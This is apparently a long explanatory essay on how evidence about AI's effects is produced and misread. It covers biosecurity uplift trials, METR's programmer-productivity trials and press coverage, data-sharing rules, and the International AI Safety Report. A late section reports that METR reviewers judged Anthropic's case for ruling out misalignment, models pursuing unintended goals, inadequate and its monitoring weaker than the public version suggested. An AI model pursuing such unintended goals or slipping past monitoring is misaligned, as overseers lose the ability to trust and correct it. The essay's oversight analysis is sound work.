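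Control groups are also hard to keep free of AI. Patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere, as one interviewee observed, but anybody with a phone can open a chatbot. If half the control group secretly uses one, the measured effect shrinks, perhaps to half its true size. In the novice trial, the researchers supplied the laptops and phones, blocked AI sites and removed the AI summaries from search results. Four of the 76 people in the control group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

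Even a well-run trial can have the wrong control group, because the right choice depends on the decision it will inform. A government deciding whether a company may release a new model needs to know what that model adds to the AI people already have, so the control group should have access to existing models. A government deciding how much to spend on biosecurity needs to know what AI adds in total, so the control group should have no AI. If each of five new models raises the success rate by two percentage points over the one before, every release looks harmless compared with its predecessor, but together they raise the rate by ten points. Researchers need both comparisons, and if they report only one, they should state which.

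Secrecy makes this evidence harder to check. The interviews covered 16 studies, and the people running three of them didn't expect to publish, for commercial or security reasons. Another interviewee complained that companies' reports often don't say whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they answered multiple-choice questions or planned something complicated. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a small effect reflects a weak model or a short test. The 2023 critic made much the same complaint about Anthropic's unpublished evidence.

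Researchers have good reason not to publish everything, because a detailed list of the steps AI made easier could help an attacker. But this doesn't justify withholding the number of participants, the time they had or the confidence interval. The interviewees suggested giving the sensitive parts to an outside panel and publishing a safer version. Researchers could split a study's registration in the same way, so that the panel at least knows which studies were never published.

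### Thirty-three guidelines for AI trials

Medicine has reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a paper must disclose. CONSORT, the best known for randomized trials, covers details such as how the researchers assigned people to groups and how many dropped out. Hong and colleagues followed it. CONSORT-AI, a version for trials of AI, adds items such as which version of the software patients' doctors used, but it is written for a medical setting and a product that stays fairly stable.

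*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes 33 guidelines for trials of AI in any field. It recommends that researchers register the plan, choose a single main outcome and score both groups' work by the same rules. They should record which AI participants actually used, including those in the control group, and report harms such as lost skills alongside benefits. They should also disclose any support from a company whose product is being tested. Most of this advice comes from fields with long experience of randomized trials.

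Applying these guidelines in 2023 would have revealed the missing control group, and much of what Hong and colleagues did two years later matches them. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines produces better studies, and that small research teams may struggle with the cost. A team that can't afford everything would do best to start with the control group and the main outcome, because good documentation can't make up for the lack of either.

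Kelly and colleagues recommend that new claims about AI's effects meet a significance threshold of 0.5% instead of the usual 5%, so that fewer false findings shape a young field. This makes sense for a company claiming that its tutor raises exam marks, but it could cause problems in safety research. In a trial of dangerous capabilities, missing a real effect can be worse than reporting a false one, and a stricter threshold makes missing one more likely. With five finishers in the control group, the novice trial's AI group would have needed 18 finishers instead of 13 to reach significance. Even 17 finishers, more than three times the control group's rate, would not have met the stricter threshold.

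The guidelines partly address this by calling for effect sizes and confidence intervals in every report, and by suggesting tests designed to show that an effect is small. For biological risk, regulators could ask for such a test by default and agree on the largest tolerable effect before the trial starts. Companies would then have a reason to pay for larger trials, because a small trial with a wide confidence interval would no longer help them show that a model is safe.

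## A sound experiment read too widely: AI tools and programmers' speed

In the same year as the novice trial, a trial of programmers had a clearer result, but people misread it too. AI tools slowed down the small group of experts in the trial, and within weeks commentators were citing this as evidence about the whole economy. When METR, the research group that ran the trial, tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools, many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI.

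### 246 tasks and a coin flip

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and reuse). On average they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code and strict standards for accepting changes.

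Each developer listed real tasks they needed to do, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in the first half of 2025.

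Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%.

Fixing the tasks in advance was the best part of the design. Many studies of programmers count lines of code or completed changes. AI can inflate both, because a developer may write longer code for the same job or split one change into three. Randomizing tasks instead of people also meant each developer worked both with and without AI, so a few unusually fast people couldn't distort the comparison.

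The 19% figure depends on a statistical adjustment. The raw gap was 34%, but judging by the developers' forecasts, the tasks in the AI group happened to be slightly harder. The developers also timed themselves, though other ways of measuring time gave similar results.

The trial is good evidence that these AI tools slowed these developers down on these projects, but much weaker evidence about anyone else. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found support for five, including the developers' deep knowledge of their own code, the size of the projects and the unreliability of the AI's suggestions, of which the developers accepted fewer than 44%. Beginners and people starting new projects don't have that deep knowledge or a million lines of existing code. The researchers say their results are consistent with large speed-ups in such cases, and that better models might speed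 up even the developers in the trial.

### From 16 developers to the US economy

The paper's title gives both the date of the AI and the kind of developer. Reuters' headline, *AI slows down some experienced software developers, study finds* (2025), kept the word "experienced" but left out the date. Slashdot's *AI Slows Down Some Experienced Software Developers, Study Finds* (2025) quotes a passage from the Reuters story saying that the researchers didn't expect a slowdown among junior engineers or people working on unfamiliar code. Allwork.Space gave the story a new headline, *AI Tools Backfire, Dramatically Slowing Down Senior Programmers, New Study Finds* (2025).

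The number also changed slightly, though this hardly matters compared with what came later. When he shared Newman (2025) in *Not So Fast*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote that AI had reduced programmers' productivity by 19 percent. But someone who takes 19% longer over each task finishes about 16% fewer tasks an hour.

In September 2025, The Atlantic's *Just How Bad Would an AI Bubble Be?* opened with the trial, under a line saying that the promise of productivity gains was propping up the entire US economy. A trial of sixteen developers provides little evidence about that claim. The post *AI coding tools make developers slower but they think they’re faster* recommended the paper to the heads of AI companies and anyone else hoping to use AI to cut staff.

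On January 5, 2026, Fortune was still calling the trial "recent" when it reran a July 2025 article, *Experienced software developers assumed AI would save them a chunk of time* (Rogelberg, 2026). The article set the trial against a forecast that AI would raise US GDP by 15%. It reported that the sample was small and that later tools might do better, but it described the trial's tools as brand new to the participants, when 93% had already used chatbots such as ChatGPT and 44% had used Cursor. It also cited the NANDA report's dubious 5% figure as a share of AI deployments.

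Two days later, Bizz Buzz's *Does AI make coders faster?* (2026) called the trial "a new study". In July 2026, more than a year after the last task, Sina reported in the headline of *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026) that writing code with AI lowers developers' efficiency by 19%, without giving a date or mentioning experience.

The ransomware paper made AI look more powerful than the evidence showed, while the headlines about this experiment made it look less powerful. A lawmaker who took those headlines at face value could conclude that AI was useless for programming and that nobody needed to prepare for AI systems that write software.

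### Which finding to put first

METR had anticipated this. In an August 2025 post on how it communicates its research, it said it had considered leading with a different result, that developers overestimate how much AI speeds them up. METR thought this result was more likely to hold elsewhere, and the evidence for it was stronger. The confidence interval for the slowdown starts at 2%, close to zero, but even a 2% slowdown is 22 percentage points away from the developers' belief that AI had cut their time by 20%.

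The argument against playing down the slowdown was that METR might be wrong about which result would last. Many of its staff thought AI was advancing quickly and worried that the world was unprepared. Playing down the slowdown would have suited those views, and would have misled people if those views were mistaken. The slowdown was also hard to reconcile with METR's earlier research, which had found AI systems completing longer and longer tasks.

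METR expected many people to see only its main chart, so it put the slowdown in the chart's title and added as much context as would fit. If METR had not summarized the result, people who knew less about the trial would have done it instead.

This seems to have been the right decision, even though the slowdown was repeated much more widely than its caveats. Researchers who bury a result because readers may misuse it are asking for a lot of trust. A headline about developers misjudging AI's effect would have been open to the same misuse, since that evidence came from the same 16 people. By May 2026, METR still knew of no other study that had compared self-reports with measured times for the same people and the same outcome. The finding is a good reason to doubt self-reported savings, but not a basis for discounting them by a standard amount.

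### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. By then many of the developers were using agents such as Claude Code, which can write and test code with little supervision.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
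| Second trial, returning | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR's bigger worry was that the data were unreliable. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the inconvenience.

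A hypothetical example shows how this hides a speed-up. A developer has ten tasks that would each take her four hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to one hour each.

| Tasks she submits to the trial | Average without AI | Average with AI | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 4 hours | 2.8 hours | 30% less time |
| All but three of those AI speeds up | 4 hours | 3.6 hours | 11% less time |
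| Only the six AI doesn't affect | 4 hours | 4 hours | No effect |

In every row, the comparison is fair for the tasks in the trial. The coin flip can't fix the problem because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit. Recruiting more developers like her can't fix it either.

Problems also arose after tasks were randomly assigned. One participant completed none of the tasks meant to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR concluded that developers were probably faster with AI than they had been a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster.

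METR published the data, so outsiders could try to estimate how much the missing tasks mattered. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) found a 6% speed-up over the whole sample, with 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest. TFD then assumed that half the work was missing and that this missing work resembled the work AI helped most, which gave a speed-up of about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favor a high figure and warned that no calculation can recover tasks nobody recorded. The 20% figure is useful as a rough indication of how large the bias might be, but it is unsuitable for a briefing.

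People misread the second trial in both directions. In *METR's developer productivity research*, Bowley (2026) was already correcting posts that claimed an 18% productivity boost. In August, a review article, *Vibe Coding* (2026), reported that the original group's estimate was "essentially unchanged", when it had gone from tasks taking 19% longer with AI to 18% shorter. METR may have contributed to that mistake by writing of "a speedup of -18%", which literally means a slowdown. METR's summary for supporters, its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), was bolder than its post. It says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration", but adds that the method had become unreliable.

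### Asking people, and comparing two models

Surveys avoid the problem because respondents don't have to give up AI. In the survey where technical workers reported a threefold gain in speed, METR also asked 349 of them how AI's contribution had changed. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected it to be 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027.

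These answers are hard to interpret. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed cold or from directories replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. They may have learned from the first trial to distrust their impressions, or they may have overcorrected and estimated too low.

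A newer design keeps the randomization and drops the AI-free group. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on November 30, participants had eight hours to reduce the running time of the same program for training an AI model. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants could not hold back tasks, and none had to work without AI. But the pilot measures only what one model adds over another on a single task, while most of the public argument is about what AI adds in total.

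### More code, fewer extra releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied what programmers produce in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases (finished versions that people can install). In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose, but people's total use of new apps did not.

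An advocate could accurately quote 180%, and a skeptic zero. The figures for releases and use are more relevant to a forecast of economic growth, though they leave out software that companies write for themselves. Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and get it released. They can't tell whether the new apps are poor or customers haven't found them yet.

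Review was also the bottleneck at a software company whose chief technology officer ordered a doubling of output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of its developers. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The number per developer nearly doubled, but only in the tenth month, and by then each reviewer was handling about twice as many. A growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, so the quality of the code may not have suffered. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar bottleneck across 718 firms.

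None of these three studies was randomized, and the developers and firms that expected to gain most may have adopted AI first. Comparing them with their own past or with close matches probably doesn't remove all the resulting bias.

The company's gains were largest in code projects created since 2022 and barely present in the old ones. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on projects that were ten years old on average. The models of early 2025 may therefore explain only part of the original slowdown, and old, complicated code may still be where AI helps least.

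### Dates and models in citations

Even specialists cite the 19% slowdown without its context. Papers by He et al. and Demirer et al. don't say when it happened or which models the developers used, and both came out after METR's second trial. Most of their readers are researchers who can look up these details, but a legislator reading a summary of a summary probably won't.

In early 2025, 16 experienced developers working on their own large open-source projects took 19% longer when they could use AI, mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. That one sentence includes the missing information. One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, accepted a similarly narrow claim as quite plausible but warned about the broader ones people would make. A headline may be too short for the details of the study, but the first paragraph of an article or a government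 briefing has room for them. Including them also makes it awkward to follow with a conclusion about the US economy.

Most readers don't know how quickly a finding goes out of date, so a date alone doesn't help them. A briefing could also give each finding a review date, as a GRADE rating of AI evidence should. For results that depend heavily on the model, six months after the last data were collected seems reasonable. METR's first trial would then have been due for review in December 2025, a few weeks before Fortune ran its article again. A reporter who called METR at that point would have learned that a second trial was under way. Findings about how organizations review code may need review less often, since organizations change more slowly than models.

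METR described the first result as a "snapshot" of early-2025 AI soon after publishing it, and has since marked the original post as out of date, according to Angels Den's *The 3x is a feeling*. But a notice on METR's website doesn't update the copies at Fortune or Sina. The review date has to appear in the document that cites the study, so that anyone about to repeat the number sees it.

People could use review dates to throw out results they dislike. A company could dismiss every unfavorable trial because it has since released a new model. To prevent this, somebody should be required to look for new evidence when a review date passes, and the old result should stay in the briefing, with its date, until they find some. The entry for METR's result would now read that AI slowed these developers in early 2025, that it has probably sped them up since, and that nobody has a reliable figure for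 how much.

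## Expert review: journals, official rules and the International AI Safety Report

METR published the data from its second trial of programmers so outsiders could check its work. In September 2026, a journal of the American Psychological Association (APA) retracted a paper on generative AI and confidence at work because its author wouldn't share her data, even with the editors. Both that paper and the retracted meta-analysis on ChatGPT and learning had passed peer review.

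### What journal reviewers can see

The paper's only author, Sarah Baldeo, heads a company that sells AI consulting. She reported on 1,923 adults in the United States and Canada who did work-like tasks with help from AI. The APA issued a press release when the paper appeared in April, and TIME and Futurism covered it. Retraction Watch's *Journal investigating paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* reports that Sandra Grinschgl, a researcher at the University of Bern, then noticed that the bars in one chart didn't match their labels. She and two colleagues went through the paper with a checklist and concluded that some results looked "mathematically impossible". Other readers found a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. One of Grinschgl's colleagues pointed out that the title mentions cognitive harm, which the study hadn't measured.

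Baldeo blamed the chart on a rendering error and supplied a different reference. She also gave the journal proof that a Canadian ethics board had approved the study, which the paper hadn't mentioned. But she refused to hand over the data, and the journal retracted the paper, according to Retraction Watch's *CEO of AI company loses paper on cognitive impact of generative AI* (2026). Without the data, nobody else can check whether the results are right, though the retraction doesn't establish that she invented anything.

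The peer reviewers could have caught the problems with the chart and title, and the false reference, without seeing any data. They missed them, which is fairly normal. Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in papers they sent to medical reviewers, and the average reviewer reported about three.

Reviewers can also catch some wrong numbers with arithmetic. If 20 people rate their confidence with a whole number from 1 to 5, the total is a whole number, so the average must be a multiple of 0.05 and cannot be 3.47. This check works only for small groups. With 1,923 people, any average with two decimal places is possible, so a reviewer who suspects a mistake needs the data file.

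Journals differ in whether they ask for it. The Transparency and Openness Promotion guidelines, which many journals use, describe three strengths of rule.

| Rule | Before publication | Likely effect on Baldeo's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The author states whether the data are available | None, if she had stated that they weren't |
| Sharing | The author puts the data in a public repository | Her refusal would have stopped the paper before the press release |
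| Verification | Someone else also reruns the analysis and gets the same results | The same, and mismatched numbers would have come to light if she had shared the data |

The weakest rule, under which authors promise to share data on request, achieves little. When researchers led by Mirko Gabelica requested the data for 1,792 papers with such a promise, 93% of authors refused or didn't reply. The American Economic Association has used the strictest rule since 2019. After an editor conditionally accepts a paper, the data editor's team checks its data and code, and final acceptance depends on the result.

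*Management Science*, a business journal, began requiring data and code in the same year, and more than 700 researchers later tried to reproduce nearly 500 of its papers. Among papers under the new rule, they largely reproduced 95% of those whose data they could get and whose code they could run, and 68% overall. For 29% of papers, they couldn't get at least some of the data, often because it belonged to a company. Before the rule, only 12% of papers had come with the necessary files, and the researchers could reproduce just over half of those.

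The exception for confidential data is a serious gap for research on AI at work. Toner-Rodgers could have told a journal that his agreement with the materials company prevented him from sharing its records. Even a complete file doesn't show where the numbers came from. If a researcher had invented the data for 1,923 people, the code would still reproduce the published results.

Still, a data file gives investigators something to examine. Retraction Watch reported that in September 2026 another psychology journal retracted a 2002 paper on deadlines, co-written by the behavioral scientist Dan Ariely, days after outsiders published analyses showing that someone had tampered with the data. The retraction came 24 years after publication. Journals would do better to require the data file before they accept a paper, while the author still needs the editor's approval.

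### Peer review inside government

The US Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued its *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* in December 2004. The bulletin requires agencies to have "influential scientific information" peer reviewed before they release it. Information counts as influential if it is likely to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. The reviewers can't have helped produce the work, and the agency must publish their report and their names.

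The requirements are stricter for a scientific assessment that could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, or that is novel, controversial or likely to set a precedent. The agency must generally choose reviewers from outside its staff and answer them in writing. A national estimate of AI's effect on jobs could easily qualify.

Britain's nearest equivalent is the Treasury's *Aqua Book*, first published in 2015. It followed a 2012 case in which errors in the transport department's calculations forced the government to cancel the award of a rail franchise. For each piece of analysis, someone other than the analyst must act as "analytical assurer", making sure that the checks were adequate and telling the decision-maker about any remaining weaknesses. The amount of checking depends on the stakes, and for the riskiest work it can include outside expert review. Unlike the US bulletin,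 the *Aqua Book* doesn't require departments to publish reviewers' reports.

Both sets of rules apply to what government bodies produce or adopt, and much of the evidence in AI debates comes from elsewhere.

| Document | US bulletin | *Aqua Book* |
|---|---|---|
| A think tank's paper | Only if an agency releases the findings in support of its own position | Only if a department builds the findings into its own analysis |
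| A consultant's report for the government | If the agency releases it and it is influential | Yes |
| A report by legislators' staff | No | No |

So neither would have required a review of the Blair institute's forecast, the "hoax" paper on water or the Senate staff's figure of 97 million jobs. The bulletin doesn't cover the Congressional Research Service either, because the service works for Congress. Think tanks probably have to stay exempt, since a government that could decide which of their papers were fit to publish would have a dangerous power over its critics. But legislators could set rules for their own staff. A committee that publishes a job forecast could ask two labor economists for comments and print them at the back.

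The *Aqua Book* is meant for analyses like the British government's £45 billion savings estimate. If anyone reviewed that estimate, their conclusions aren't public. A similar estimate from a US agency might not be reviewed at all, because the bulletin exempts budget and financial information.

Rules also fail when nobody applies them. In May 2025 a White House commission published a report on children's health, and the news site NOTUS found that at least seven of its sources didn't exist. The day after the report came out, President Trump signed an order requiring "gold standard science" from federal agencies, including unbiased peer review.

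### Writing the International AI Safety Report

Peer reviewers usually judge one study at a time, but a lawmaker often wants to know what the research as a whole supports. The International AI Safety Report attempts that broader assessment for the risks of general-purpose AI. Governments asked for it at a summit in Britain in 2023, and full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026.

More than 100 independent experts worked on the 2026 International AI Safety Report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A writing group drafts the chapters, with staff support from Britain's AI Security Institute. Experts nominated by more than 30 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations then comment on the drafts, as do senior advisers and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide what to change, and no government can remove text.

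The report's writers also decide which studies are good enough. Bommasani (2025) notes in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that the 2025 edition didn't restrict itself to peer-reviewed work. Its writers judged sources by their originality, their impact and how open they were about methods, limitations and opposing views. Requiring peer review would have excluded many of the newest findings, but without that rule readers have to trust the writers' judgment. Government support matters for the same reason, and it has weakened. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, as Bengio confirmed to TIME.

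Where experts disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes the positions. On jobs, the 2026 edition reports that some economists expect new work to make up for lost jobs, while others expect employment and wages to fall sharply. It also reports that early evidence shows no effect on total employment but some signs of weaker demand for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. This account is fair and doesn't invent a consensus, but it doesn't show whether economists are evenly split or whether one side has much better data.

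A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI announced its o3 model a few weeks before the 2025 edition came out, and Bengio had to add a note about it. The team has since published two shorter updates between full editions, in October and November 2025.

The change in wording on biological weapons between editions is easy to misread. According to the 2025 summary, new models could write better instructions for making pathogens and toxins than those written by experts with PhDs, but it was uncertain whether the instructions would help novices in practice. According to the 2026 summary, several developers had added safeguards because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons.

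The newer sentence makes a weaker claim about the models, although it sounds more alarming. "Couldn't exclude" describes what the companies' tests could show. A company that ran a poor test, or none, couldn't exclude the possibility either. The novice laboratory trial, which came out too late for this edition, couldn't exclude a large benefit even though it found no sign of one on its main outcome. If a legislator's briefing shortened the sentence to "companies found that AI helps novices make biological weapons", it would present a failure to rule out this help as a finding that it occurs.

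### Confidence terms with numbers attached

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, limits this kind of drift by giving its authors a fixed vocabulary. When they can estimate a probability, they choose from a list like this one:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
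| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

A separate scale expresses confidence in a finding, from very low to very high. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence rises with both, and authors generally attach a probability only when confidence is high.

The AI safety report doesn't tie its words to numbers in this way. For the claim that AI models from mid-2025 greatly improved a novice's chance of completing difficult laboratory work, there is one large trial, with a very wide confidence interval, and studies of computer-based tasks point to bigger effects than the laboratory results do. In the IPCC's terms, the evidence is limited and agreement is low, so confidence in the claim would be low. This wouldn't mean that the claim is probably false, only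 that nobody should rely heavily on its being true or false.

Readers can misinterpret fixed terms. David Budescu and colleagues found that ordinary readers take "very likely" to mean something much closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. Readers did better when the number appeared beside the term, and the AI report could easily include numbers in the same way.

### Should a conference lead a consensus?

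Bommasani, who contributed to the 2025 safety report, considers it the best summary of the evidence available but thinks that a summary isn't enough. He wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to lead a process in which scientists work toward agreement. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in person in 2024. He proposes a year-round working group, a special track for papers that look for common ground, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after.

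He would start with questions that depend on technical knowledge. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them with "state of the art" methods, but scientists haven't agreed which methods those are. They also disagree about whether the amount of computing used to train a model is a good way to decide which models a law should cover.

Many researchers would object that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. Bommasani answers that NeurIPS already accepts papers on AI policy and that its scope has always grown. Others would say that AI researchers are too divided, but he replies that climate scientists were too, and that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it. For example, the 2025 safety report found broad agreement that the danger of open models should be judged by how much they add to what people can already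 do. The 2023 student exercise on pandemics did not make that comparison.

The slow pace of consensus reviews is a bigger problem. The IPCC has produced six full assessments in 37 years, while four leading AI models came out during the eight-week novice trial. A consensus on the best way to test a model could therefore be out of date before the next conference.

Pressure to agree can also hide the possibilities that matter most. In 2007 the IPCC projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimeters by the end of the century. The range left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow because the report's authors couldn't agree on how to estimate it, so a hurried reader could mistake 59 centimeters for the worst case. Bommasani acknowledges this criticism of the IPCC and notes that extreme risks are where AI experts disagree most.

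The choice of experts also matters. NeurIPS depends heavily on the AI industry for money, attendance and leadership. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage that dependence, but they can't supply missing expertise. AI researchers are well placed to judge tests of AI models, but a consensus on AI's effects on water needs hydrologists, and one on jobs needs labor economists. Even on programming, the machine-learning specialists who forecast the result of METR's first trial were badly wrong.

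The surveys look the most promising of the three proposals because they are cheap and quick to repeat, and they would show how many researchers hold each view without pushing anyone to agree. The UN has meanwhile created its own 40-member scientific panel on AI. The United States voted against its members' appointment in February 2026, so this panel has also started without the backing of the country where most of the leading AI companies are based.

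### Reviewing what a company keeps private

Conference debaters and the safety report's writers work mainly from public evidence, but some of the most important evidence about AI's risks is inside AI companies. In an August 2026 report on the risks of its models, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

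Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three METR staff, read the unpublished version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they said their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

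Jurkovic and colleagues saw Anthropic's account of its evidence but not the underlying records, and they describe the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. A veto matters even when a company doesn't use it, because reviewers may soften criticism in advance, and the public may never hear about a review that the company blocks.

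Anthropic has since changed the terms, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. From October 15, six METR staff had almost the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk team. Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis, but it kept the right to remove confidential information.

The next reviews, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, showed what deeper access can reveal. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that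 "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but it implied that the speedup was well below two, which the private figures didn't support.

This difference could matter for safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

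METR has endorsed Anthropic's conclusion about the level of risk several times while criticizing the case for it. The first time was in October 2025, according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. A headline that "independent reviewers agree" would be accurate each time but would omit most of what they found.

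Readers also have to take more of the newest assessment on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR was free to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) recommends similar disclosure for all outside testing of AI models, with companies encouraged to publish the results and how much time and access the testers had. A legislator can use a table like METR's to ask the company about specific items, though not to reconstruct the missing evidence.

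## How much evidence should a rule on AI need?

Legislators often have to vote on a rule while some of the evidence is missing, redacted or not yet available. The evidentiary threshold is how strong the evidence must be before a government acts. In 2024, supporters and opponents of a California AI safety bill disagreed about where to set that threshold, though nearly everyone involved said they favored relying on evidence.

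### The fight over SB 1047

The bill, SB 1047, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack or the shutdown of a power grid, and take reasonable steps to reduce any danger they found. They would also have needed a way to shut down models in their possession.

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, asked the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, to put it aside for further study. In her letter, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models. She cited a paper on open models by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, who had concluded that existing research was too thin to measure the added risk. That is different from thorough research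 finding little evidence of risk. Lofgren's stronger objection was that the bill based developers' liability on tests and official guidance that did not yet exist.

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) answered that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named weapons as a potential threat from their models. He also cited the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who expected AI to be able to create new pathogens soon. These were warnings and forecasts, and Esvelt had co-written the 2023 student exercise that lacked a control group. Wiener's best argument was that legislators would never pass anything if they waited for completely clear standards.

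Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, but he also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His most specific complaint was that the bill selected models by cost, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. More evidence that large models are dangerous would not have answered that complaint. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked empirical evidence "patently absurd".

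### The case for a high standard and more evidence

Five days before the veto, 17 researchers published a short statement, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that the evidence of risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy", but they defined neither phrase. They recommended studying marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that posed by existing tools such as search engines, and drawing up a blueprint that matches possible future conditions with policy responses.

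After the veto, Newsom commissioned a study from three academics, including Fei-Fei Li, who had signed the statement. The result was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). A month later, Rishi Bommasani and a larger group of experts took a similar position. According to Stanford HAI, their central idea is to use policy to speed up research, so that governments aren't "paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence".

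The California report accepts more kinds of evidence than medicine usually does. It describes the science of AI as too young to rely mainly on randomized trials, so it also counts comparisons with earlier technologies, simulations and adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave. It gives the example of a nuclear weapon, which people can predict would do extensive damage without watching one explode.

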